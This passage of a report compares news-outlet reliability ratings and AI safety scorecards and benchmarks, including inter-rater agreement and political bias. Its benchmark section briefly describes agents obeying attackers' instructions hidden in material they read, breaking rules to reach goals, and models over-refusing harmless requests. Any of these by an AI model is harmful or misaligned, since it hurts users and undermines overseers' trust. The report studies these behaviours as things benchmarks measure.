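Researchers who use the same rater can also choose different thresholds. Two studies of the social network Bluesky used NewsGuard's ratings. *MurkySky* (2025) counted every source below 60 points as unreliable. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) called sources with 30 points or fewer "low-credibility" and those above 60 mainstream. A link to an outlet with 50 points, which was Breitbart's score in Lin's data, would count as unreliable in the first study and belong to neither group in the second, so the two studies'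 headline percentages measure different things.

### Agreement on individual criteria

*A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) looks at why two raters disagree. It compares NewsGuard's ratings of 31 Italian outlets with those of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), for which Pratelli and Petrocchi had carried out the Italian assessment. Both raters passed 20 outlets and both failed four. NewsGuard passed the other seven, but GDI failed them.

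The two raters thus agreed on 77% of the 31 outlets, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. NewsGuard passed 27 of the outlets, so a rater who passed every outlet without reading any would have agreed with it 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For these outlets it is about 0.42, which is well above 0 but much less impressive than 77%.

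Pratelli and Petrocchi also matched each NewsGuard criterion with the GDI criteria closest to it and counted how often the verdicts agreed.

| NewsGuard criterion | Outlets with matching verdicts |
|---|---|
| Separates news from opinion | 100% |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 97% |
| Presents information responsibly | 94% |
| Does not repeatedly publish false content | 71% |
| Corrects errors | 52% |
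| Discloses ownership and financing | 32% |
| Labels advertising | 23% |
| Reveals who is in charge | 16% |

This is surprising, because whether a headline is deceptive seems like a matter of opinion, while anyone can check whether a site names its owner. The most likely explanation is that the disclosure criteria have similar names but measure different things. NewsGuard checks whether a site discloses its ownership and financing. GDI counted how many sources of revenue it could identify, because an outlet that depends on one or two may have a conflict of interest. A newspaper that openly declares a single wealthy backer could satisfy NewsGuard and score badly with GDI. Raters will therefore agree on narrow disclosure questions, such as those in the transparency checklists for AI developers, only if they define the questions in the same way.

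The near-perfect agreement on content may not show that the raters judge well. If almost every outlet passes a criterion, two raters will match on it regardless. The assessments also took place at different times and used different articles, and Pratelli and Petrocchi are computer scientists, while NewsGuard employs journalists.

Some earlier researchers had found less agreement than Lin and colleagues did. According to Lin and colleagues, one 2020 comparison of fake news lists measured agreement by how many domains the lists had in common, and a 2019 study included less credible and non-expert ratings. The first objection is a good one. Two lists of 500 bad sites may share only 100 names because their makers looked at different parts of the internet, and neither may have any quarrel with the other's choices. The second is less convincing, since leaving out the raters one considers poor will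 usually raise agreement among those who remain. (How ordinary people's ratings compare with experts' is a question for the section on political bias.)

### How ratings change over time

A rater should also agree with its own earlier ratings unless the outlet has changed. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* (Lühring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) found that NewsGuard's scores and coverage had been fairly stable since 2022, especially for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada. According to a separate summary of the paper, NewsGuard reviewed a source every 249 days on average, but a score changed about every 570 days.

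NewsGuard's average score nevertheless fell from 71.8 in 2019 to 63.6 in 2024. Most of the fall came from adding lower-scoring sites as the database grew from 2,375 sources to 12,288. The average alone could mislead someone into thinking that journalism had got worse or that NewsGuard had become stricter.

Thresholds can make small changes in an outlet's score look large. Lühring and colleagues repeated an earlier study of links that politicians had posted on Twitter, using versions of the NewsGuard database from different dates. With the 2024 version, the share of links from the far-right German party AfD that were rated untrustworthy roughly doubled, even though the posts were the same. Almost the whole increase came from the tabloid *Bild*, which the party's politicians often linked to and whose score had slipped below the 60-point threshold. The results stayed stable when the researchers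 used the scores themselves instead of a two-way label. In the Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), co-author Lasser therefore recommends using the point score wherever possible.

Moving an outlet across the threshold doesn't always change the results much. After NewsGuard moved both Fox News and MSNBC into its unreliable group, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *Republicans Are Increasingly Sharing Misinformation*, reran an analysis of the news that US election candidates shared. The results changed only slightly, although the gap between sitting Republicans and Republican challengers shrank. Relabelling an outlet changes a comparison between two groups most when the outlet accounts for a large share of one group's links and a small share of the other's.

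A single judgment can also change a score substantially. The *New York Times* had a perfect score in Lin's data, but Press Gazette reported that it later dropped to 87.5 because NewsGuard decided that the newspaper no longer separated news from opinion well enough. NewsGuard's marking is all-or-nothing, so the *Times* lost all 12.5 points for that criterion. The newspaper replied that it had always presented news and opinion as distinct.

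An outlet's political lean rating can change, for example from "Center" to "Lean Left", even when its journalism hasn't. AllSides lists changes in the political climate among its reasons for revising ratings, alongside new owners and editorial decisions. This is consistent with its aim of showing where the public would place an outlet.

### Does agreement mean the raters are right?

Researchers often treat agreement among raters as a reason to trust them. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), for example, supports its use of NewsGuard by citing evidence that the scores are stable and consistent with other sets of ratings. Lin and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the differences between outlets "may be veridical" and acknowledging that any bias shared by all the raters would carry over into the combined score.

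Agreement among raters is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each of three raters wrongly fails a decent outlet one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will fail the same decent outlet less than 1% of the time. If two of them copy the third, all three will fail it 20% of the time, but the public sees three matching verdicts either way.

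Outlet raters build on one another's work, often openly. Media Bias/Fact Check counts failed fact-checks, so its scores partly reflect the judgments of fact-checkers. Science Feedback includes Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes and Lin's combined score in its consensus score, although Lin's score already contains the other two, along with the Iffy index. A mistake by Media Bias/Fact Check can therefore enter the consensus directly, through Lin's score, and through the Iffy index inside Lin's score. As a result, several raters may appear to agree that an outlet is untrustworthy when only one of them has read it.

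Combining ratings also adds new judgments. Science Feedback turned Ad Fontes's scores into ranks, with the worst outlet at 0 and the best at 1. If the ranks were evenly spread, about 60% of the outlets would fall below 0.60, compared with 29% on Lin's scale, without any change in the outlets themselves. The French weekly *Courrier International* describes newspapers in words, which an analyst at Science Feedback converted into numbers. *Bild* got 0.5 because the weekly had written that the newspaper's circulation was more impressive than its quality.

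Raters who work independently may still make the same error because they share an idea of what good journalism looks like. NewsGuard, GDI and the Journalism Trust Initiative all look for disclosed ownership and a way of correcting mistakes. A local blogger who has neither would probably score badly with all three, even if their stories were accurate. A better test than agreement would be to take random articles from outlets across the whole range of scores, remove the outlets' names, and have people check the claims. If outlets with 90 points made far fewer errors than those with 50, that would support the scores without relying on other raters.

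Outsiders would need the scores to run that test, and NewsGuard restricts their publication. Its terms allowed Lin and colleagues to print only five example ratings, so Common Dreams has no NewsGuard score in the table above. They also had to leave NewsGuard out of their published combined score. They report that including it made little difference, but nobody can check this without a licence. GDI's contract also prevented Pratelli and Petrocchi from publishing its Italian scores, so readers can't find out which seven outlets the two raters disagreed about.

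NewsGuard has an understandable reason not to release its data for free, since a free copy would undercut its sales. It does offer licences for academic research, and the page that describes them quotes praise from Lühring's paper, which calls the database the most widely used of its kind. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), a conference talk on the same work, also calls the database the most comprehensive available, but adds that "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it".

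### Language models as raters

Some researchers have asked whether AI models could rate outlets more cheaply than people can. Yang and Menczer audited nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023). In an early round, they gave ChatGPT the names of more than 7,000 outlets, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with those of human experts.

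Later results look much better. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) reports rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets and those of Media Bias/Fact Check. But the models may agree with the site because they read its ratings during training. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations. The true influence could be much larger, since a model can use what it has read without naming the source. This would be the copying problem again, and it's harder to trace than when one website takes another's list.

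Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) found further signs that models rely on reputation. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, they showed six models the homepages of 2,286 outlets and asked them to classify each one as reliable or unreliable. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They did worse on reliable outlets. Two models wrongly rated about a third of these as unreliable, and made this mistake most often with right-leaning outlets.

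The researchers then gave the models only the web address. On an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.86 with the homepage to 0.78 without it, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 0.79 to 0.77. A model that sees only an address must rely on what it learned about the outlet in training, which is little help with a new or obscure site, where a cheap rater would be most useful. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam found that larger models often declined to rate outlets they had too little information about, which is inconvenient but less misleading than making things up, as smaller models were more likely to do.

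*Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided the problem of reputation by having GPT-4o judge individual articles. For each of 352 Italian articles, the model answered questions based on GDI's criteria, such as whether the language was sensational. For comparison, two people judged each article without knowing who had published it. The model agreed well with the people on whether an article attacked a person or group (kappa 0.71). It agreed much less on sensational language (kappa 0.17), because it often rated articles as mildly sensational when the people saw no sensationalism.

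When the researchers reduced the four possible answers about sensational language to two, the kappa rose to 0.55, because most of the disagreements had been between neighbouring answers, such as "neutral" and "quite neutral", that were now merged. Fewer labels can raise agreement on ordinary cases, but they make the ratings of borderline cases like *Bild* more volatile. The human ratings were also an imperfect standard, since the raters disagreed on at least one question in 226 of the articles even though they could consult each other when in doubt.

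## Do AI scorecards agree with one another?

AI scorecards that grade companies rank them in a broadly similar order, but only a handful of companies appear on more than one scorecard. Safety benchmarks cover many more models and agree much less, partly because they test different things and score answers differently.

### Reviewers on the same panel

The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, which may shield them from pressure by the companies. The body of its report also gives no range or standard deviation for any grade, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, 2.66 to 2.28, is bigger than disagreement among the reviewers could produce.

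Suppose that seven reviewers grade two invented companies:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.43 |
| Company B | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.10 |
| Difference | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

Company A leads by 0.33 on average, and six of the seven reviewers put it ahead. The standard error, which estimates how much that average would vary between panels, is 0.14 (the standard deviation of the seven differences, 0.37, divided by the square root of seven). Multiplying it by 2.45, the usual factor for a 95% interval with seven observations, gives a margin of 0.34, so the interval for the gap runs from about −0.01 to 0.67. The interval just includes zero, so the panel hasn't quite shown that A is better. Without reviewer 2, it would run from 0.24 to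 0.66, and A's lead would look secure.

Someone who knew only the spread of each company's grades would get a wider interval, from −0.10 to 0.76, because they couldn't compare each reviewer's two grades. In this example, reviewers who are strict with A tend to be strict with B too, and that comparison cancels out their strictness.

Anthropic's real lead of 0.38 is a little larger than A's and comes from averaging six domains, which may make it steadier, though not every reviewer graded every domain. The gap of only 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud could easily be due to chance. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.01.

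The same uncertainty affects changes in grades over time. Five companies' letter grades changed between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, including DeepSeek's, which fell from D to F. The institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer between those editions, so a changed grade may not mean that the company changed. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting them choose their own weights makes consistency harder.

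### Two scorecards and eight companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores disclosure, covers eight of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Rank | Transparency index, December 2025 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 46 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 35 | 3 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2.01 | 3 | 41 | 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 31 | 5 |
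| Alibaba | 0.87 | 5 | 26 | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 7 | 32 | 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 8 | 18 | 7 |

The rank correlation between the two scorecards is 0.79. With only eight companies, the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.96, so the true agreement could be anything from weak to nearly perfect. Leaving out Anthropic lowers the correlation to 0.68, while leaving out DeepSeek raises it to 0.93. Most of the agreement comes from both scorecards ranking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three. Among the other five companies, the correlation is 0.2. Outlet raters similarly agree more when a list mixes national newspapers with fake news sites.

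The two scorecards would probably agree to some extent even if open companies were no safer than secretive ones, because the AI Safety Index relies mostly on what companies publish. The index also uses other raters' work, including SaferAI's indicators, tracking of safety research by the website AI Lab Watch, and results from benchmarks such as Stanford's HELM Safety, so its agreement with any of these would be little evidence that its ratings are accurate.

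The transparency index has a rank correlation of 0.91 with the AI Safety Index's grades for current harms, which cover matters such as benchmark results, privacy and safety incidents. Its correlation with the grades for information sharing is only 0.75, although one would expect those to match it best. Eight companies with several tied grades are too few to conclude much from the difference. Still, a high correlation between two scorecards is poor evidence that they measure the same thing if one of them correlates just as well with something else.

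A scorecard can also differ from its own earlier editions. Of the six companies the transparency index has scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the top two in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Some companies did stop disclosing certain information, but the index team also changed how it gathered evidence in 2024 and rewrote the questions in 2025.

### Benchmarks that test the same models

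Small samples can suggest patterns that aren't there. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. Among seven models, those that scored higher on one benchmark tended to score lower on another, with a rank correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The comparison above covers only eight companies, so it deserves similar caution.

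But larger samples don't always bring agreement. For *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks. Overall agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10, no better than random rankings would give. W is 1 when every benchmark ranks the models identically. The table shows scores for five of the models on three of the benchmarks, where higher is worse.

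| Model | Carries out harmful requests (AgentHarm) | Obeys hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | Breaks rules to reach a goal (ODCV-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes when its user asks for it. AgentDojo tests whether an agent follows an attacker's instructions hidden in material it reads during a harmless task. Grok did worst of the 11 models scored on harmful requests, by a margin far too large to be chance. It also had the best score for resisting hidden instructions, clearly ahead of the models at 1.00, though its lead over GPT-OSS-120B could be chance. Li and colleagues suggest that highly capable agents follow hidden instructions because they follow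 any instructions they find.

The value of 0.10 probably overstates the conflict. The fourth benchmark, InjecAgent, gave 10 of the 12 models a perfect score, so it could hardly rank them. On AgentHarm, each model attempted only 50 tasks, and many of the differences between their scores are within the margin of error.

Adding more benchmarks to an average may not help much either. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) estimated how well a model's average safety score would hold up if testers had picked other benchmarks or other scaffolds (the software built around a model). On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, although with five models the interval ran from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and relatively badly on others. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds instead of four of each would raise the estimate only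 to 0.51.

Benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing should agree more closely. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They later excluded eight of the benchmarks as too easy or unreliable. Benchmarks of knowledge or reasoning generally ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks of safety concepts, such as bias and refusal, often correlated weakly with one another, and some pairs correlated negatively.

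Accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, correlated better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to pick who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced or may just reason badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that developers report for new commercial models.

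There is also evidence against giving models a single safety score. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for the underlying traits that best explain models' results on eight safety benchmarks. One trait explained 47% of the variance between models. Three traits, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, together explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests is about as likely as any other to give true answers.

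The names of these traits may be too simple, because the way the benchmarks score answers may have helped to create the groups. All four benchmarks behind refusal strictness use language models as judges, while both benchmarks behind contextual harm use a program that looks for matching text. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Whether two of these used an AI judge was a better predictor of how well they correlated than whether they were said to measure the same concept.

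### Who judges the answers

Benchmarks usually differ in both their prompts and their scoring, so when they disagree, it is hard to tell which is the cause. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the two effects by pairing the prompts of each of five benchmarks with the scoring methods of all five. They tested 13 open models and collected each answer only once, so every scoring method was applied to the same answers.

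The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scoring method rated 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe, while the other four methods rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The benchmark's method counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the method that gave 12% checks for specific harmful details. Across the experiment, changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099). But this was true of only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small.

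The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks whichever combination the researchers used. The models in the middle moved around, and one that its makers had adapted for finance ranged across nine of the 13 positions. This is inconvenient for buyers, who are more likely to be choosing between two decent models than between the best and the worst. Outlet ratings show a similar pattern.

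Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, with average rank correlations of about 0.84 and 0.85. The correlations were only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. If someone asks how data breaches can expose private information and the model explains it in general terms, some scoring methods count the explanation as unsafe, while others do so only if it includes usable steps.

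AI judges also make plain mistakes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on R-Judge, a benchmark of how well models spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5, and it correctly passed only 61% of the harmless records. Three of the five scoring methods in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment use GPT-4o mini as their judge, although judging a single answer may be easier than judging an agent's record. The model is old, and newer judges are probably better, but the old judge's errors remain in a benchmark if its developers keep that judge so that scores stay comparable.

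R-Judge's headline score is also flawed, because it gives no direct credit for recognising harmless behaviour. A judge that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models, even though all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Using several AI judges reduces the influence of any one of them. ODCV-Bench uses four, and leaves out a judge's verdicts on models from its own family. The four agree well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. But AI judges may share mistakes that people wouldn't make, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human judgments.

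People also disagree about harm. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks Li and colleagues catalogued, none systematically examines how judgments of safety differ between cultures, languages or legal systems, and most definitions of harm are Western and English-centric. A benchmark with one answer key hides any such differences, whether a person or a model applies the key. The Future of Life Institute tries to address a related problem by briefing its reviewers on Chinese regulation, so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American and European assumptions about voluntary disclosure.

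### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have faced similar disagreement among ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. An early version of the best-known study found an average correlation of 0.61 among five rating agencies, according to MIT Sloan. In the published version, *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) sorted the indicators of six agencies into common categories and split the disagreement into three parts. Scope is which attributes an agency considers. Measurement is how it assesses an attribute, for example whether it judges labour practices by a company's policies or by its record of incidents. Weight is how much each attribute counts towards the total.

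Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The percentages may differ for AI, but it is still helpful to separate the three sources.

Differences in scope seem to explain why DeepSeek ranks so differently on the two AI scorecards. The transparency index gives companies credit for disclosing how they build their models, and developers of openly available models, such as DeepSeek, score higher on average. The AI Safety Index also covers safety frameworks and governance, and DeepSeek has published no safety framework. Scope probably also explains why the transparency index doesn't agree more closely with the AI Safety Index's information sharing grades, which depend partly on whether a company has signed voluntary commitments and how it lobbies on regulation. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, by contrast, shows the effect of measurement, because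 the answers were the same and only the way of judging them changed.

The choice of domain weights has little effect on the top of the AI Safety Index. Going by the published letter grades, Anthropic does at least as well as OpenAI in all six domains, OpenAI at least as well as Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind better than Meta. No set of weights could reverse that order based on those grades. However, OpenAI leads Anthropic in risk assessment by a margin too narrow to appear in the letters, so enough weight on that domain could put OpenAI first. Weights matter more further down the ranking. Meta is ahead of Alibaba Cloud overall but behind it on current harms, so someone who cared mainly about that domain would swap them.

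Companies may do well or badly across all categories partly because of the reviewers. Berg and colleagues found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave in particular categories. A reviewer who admires Anthropic's research might likewise grade its whistleblowing policy generously. The published averages can't show whether this happened, because a company that really is careful about everything would also get similar grades in every category.

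### When disagreement is useful

Disagreement between scorecards is useful when people can trace it to a difference in what they measure, and when each scorecard's results are consistent. AgentDojo ranked models similarly in four settings, including banking and travel, so Grok's resistance to hidden instructions is probably real. That resistance matters to a firm whose agent reads emails from strangers, but a firm whose agent takes requests from the public should worry more about Grok's AgentHarm result, so an average of the two results would serve neither firm well.

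Averaging can be just as unhelpful for refusals. Desai and colleagues found that models good at refusing harmful requests tend to refuse too many harmless ones. A model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little could get the same middling combined score.

Averaging makes more sense when reviewers answer the same question from the same evidence and still differ. Some of the difference will come from carelessness or chance, and a larger panel would reduce the effect of both on the average. But some may reflect a real dispute, such as whether research on the inner workings of models is a good safety strategy. The average may then be a compromise that no reviewer holds.

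Requiring every rater to use the same method would remove much of the disagreement, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings. They argue that it would lock in an imperfect measure, make the ratings easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage improvements. They also find that the ratings contain some information despite the noise, particularly about stock returns.

Berg's 2025 summary of *Aggregate Confusion* adds that ESG ratings will keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. AI scorecards rate some things that can be checked and some that can't. If two tests disagree about how often a model gets facts wrong, someone can check the answers. But no one can check whether a company's plan for controlling AI that is more capable than people would work, at least until the company has to use the plan.

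## Are the ratings politically biased, and how could anyone tell?

NewsGuard and Ad Fontes Media both give right-leaning outlets lower scores on average than left-leaning ones. Part of that gap probably reflects a real difference in reliability, because politically balanced groups of ordinary people distrust many of the sites that experts mark down. But the published tests can't rule out that raters also treat some right-leaning outlets unfairly.

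### The charge and the reply

The best-known accusation comes from the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against liberal bias in the media. The group's *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023) reported that NewsGuard scored liberal outlets 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones, using AllSides's list to classify the outlets. Left-leaning outlets, such as *USA Today*, averaged 91 points, and right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and the *New York Post*, averaged 66, according to the Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*. The group also found that Ad Fontes rated 64% of left-leaning outlets as reliable, compared with 32% of right-leaning ones, according to The Daily Wire's *Media ratings firm trying to influence what news sites you visit*.

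NewsGuard has critics on the left too. The left-wing website Consortium News sued it for defamation and lost. CovertAction Magazine objects to NewsGuard rating alternative media when it has taken $750,000 from the Pentagon. But complaints from both sides don't show that a rater is neutral, since a rater that favors one side can still draw complaints from both.

NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), filed during its dispute with the Federal Trade Commission, answers the charge of political bias by comparing pairs of outlets. Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than *Daily Kos*. These pairs show that a conservative outlet can score higher than a liberal rival, but not that NewsGuard is fair on average, because NewsGuard chose them knowing the scores and a critic could choose three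 other pairs to argue the opposite.

### Why do Chinese state media outscore some American outlets?

In June 2026 the conservative *Washington Free Beacon* reported that NewsGuard scored two Chinese state outlets above several American ones. The scores below come from its article, *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*. Readers can use the weights of NewsGuard's criteria to work out how many points each outlet got for not publishing much false content.

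| Outlet | Score | Points for the false content criterion | All other points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Wire | 49.5 | 22 | 27.5 |
| *China Daily* | 44.5 | 22 | 22.5 |
| China Global Television Network | 44.5 | 22 | 22.5 |
| One America News | 22.5 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Newsmax | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The Federalist | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 |

Easy points for disclosure, such as those for naming an owner and editors, are not the main reason the state-run *China Daily* outscores Newsmax. NewsGuard's four disclosure criteria are worth 25 points. Given its total score of 44.5, *China Daily* can have earned at most 12.5 of them, and Newsmax must have earned at least 7.5. Disclosure can therefore explain at most 5 of the 24.5 points between them. The gap between *China Daily* and One America News is exactly the 22 points that NewsGuard assigns to its criterion on false content.

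Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Washington Free Beacon that *China Daily* passed that criterion because its false claims weren't frequent enough to fail it. He also said that NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. He conceded that China's control of information may keep some false claims from being disproved, but NewsGuard prefers missing those claims to guessing.

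That is a reasonable rule for most countries, but it rewards outlets whose governments suppress the evidence. NewsGuard's criteria do allow it to fail a state-owned outlet that uncritically quotes its government's false claims, though only "in some cases", so a reviewer could have failed *China Daily* without breaking the rules. Media Bias/Fact Check is stricter, giving the newspaper a low credibility rating and citing "State Propaganda" as the reason.

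The American outlets' low scores may still be deserved. ConWebWatch reports in *The MRC's Loud And Lame War On NewsGuard, Part 2* that One America News had to broadcast a statement that there was no widespread voter fraud in Georgia, as part of a settlement with two poll workers. But some of the evidence against Newsmax is more open to dispute. It includes an interview in which a consultant's interpretation of a video of a fatal shooting contradicted analyses by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Readers who distrust those newspapers are unlikely to accept this as clear evidence of a falsehood.

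Gene Hamilton, who heads the conservative legal group America First Legal, thinks NewsGuard shouldn't rate Chinese outlets. Leaving them out would avoid the awkward comparison, but readers would lose a warning, because a score of 44.5 points still counts as unreliable.

### What a gap in averages can't show

A 25-point gap could come from the choice of outlets, the criteria, the reviewers or real differences in quality. Most likely it comes from several of these.

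The choice of outlets can greatly change the gap. Suppose the right-leaning list had ten outlets with an average of 66, and two of them scored 20, as Newsmax does. Without those two, the average would be 77.5, and almost half of the gap would disappear. Real data show a similar effect. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) sorted search results by the political lean and NewsGuard score of their sources. About 75% of the right-leaning results on Bing came from sources with at least 60 points, compared with only 30% on another search engine. For left-leaning results, the share was above 95% on both.

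Gaps in NewsGuard's coverage probably don't explain any political skew in the ratings. Lühring and her colleagues checked the coverage by hand in the United States, Britain and Germany. NewsGuard missed almost no sites with substantial traffic, and the ones it missed didn't lean consistently to one side, according to the Complexity Science Hub. But this doesn't show whether the Media Research Center's sample was representative.

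The labels "left" and "right" are also ratings. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) explains that AllSides relies on how people perceive an outlet, while Media Bias/Fact Check looks at the outlet's positions on issues such as abortion, taxes and immigration. Other researchers have used the politics of an outlet's Facebook audience. These methods can produce odd results. Media Bias/Fact Check labels *China Daily* "Left", so a study that used its labels could include a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party in its average for left-wing outlets.

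Criteria can favour one side even when reviewers apply them honestly. Lühring points out that small partisan sites in the United States often lack editorial practices and disclosures that NewsGuard rewards, which lowers the scores of right-leaning sources in particular. She calls their trustworthiness "objectively lower" by NewsGuard's criteria. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the criteria are sound. If the right has more small sites that are accurate but don't name their owners, its average score will be lower even though its reporting is no worse.

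NewsGuard's criterion on news and opinion leaves more room for bias. The *Free Beacon* lost 12.5 points because it advances a conservative perspective without disclosing it. A reviewer who shares an outlet's politics might not notice that it has a perspective to disclose. But NewsGuard has taken the same 12.5 points from the *New York Times*. *Newsguard downgrades credibility scores for New York Times* (Maher, 2024) reported that the British channel GB News lost points in the same round.

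The *Free Beacon* counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who gave money to Democrats between 2015 and 2022, and six who gave to Republicans. These donations are a reason to test the ratings for bias, but not evidence of it. Executives and advisers don't write most of the ratings, although the chief executives do review them.

Real differences are also plausible. Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* reports that it rated 29% of right-leaning outlets low, compared with 2.9% of left-leaning ones. It suggests that journalism has too few conservatives and that right-leaning outlets report less on subjects such as science and culture. The company calls these explanations "initial musings". The first would explain a real gap without implying that conservatives care less about the truth. If most trained reporters lean left, right-leaning outlets will have fewer to hire.

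### Three ways to find the cause

Blind scoring can show whether reviewers are a source of political bias. The Global Disinformation Index hid the names of outlets from its US reviewers. A stronger test would randomly give reviewers copies of the same article, half with a left-leaning outlet's name and half with a right-leaning outlet's name. Any consistent difference in scores would have to come from the name. This wouldn't reveal unfair criteria, and it can't work for criteria such as whether a site names its owner.

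To reduce the effect of which outlets are in the sample, a researcher could match left-leaning and right-leaning outlets of similar size, age and type before looking at any scores. NewsGuard's pair of Fox News and MSNBC would probably qualify. But matching can hide a real difference. If one side has many more small sites without editors, comparing only large outlets will miss that difference.

Checking random articles for errors would show whether the scores are valid and whether they are equally valid for both sides. Suppose fact-checkers who can't see the source examine 1,000 articles from left-leaning outlets with 60 to 70 points, and 1,000 from right-leaning outlets in the same range. If they find serious errors in 40 of the first group and 20 of the second, the right-leaning outlets deserved better scores. If they find equal numbers, the scores mean much the same on both sides, even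 if one side's average score is much lower. NewsGuard could object that its scores also cover disclosure, so a fair test would use only its points for content. The fact-checkers would also have to come from both sides, or critics would accuse them of bias instead.

### Asking people from both parties

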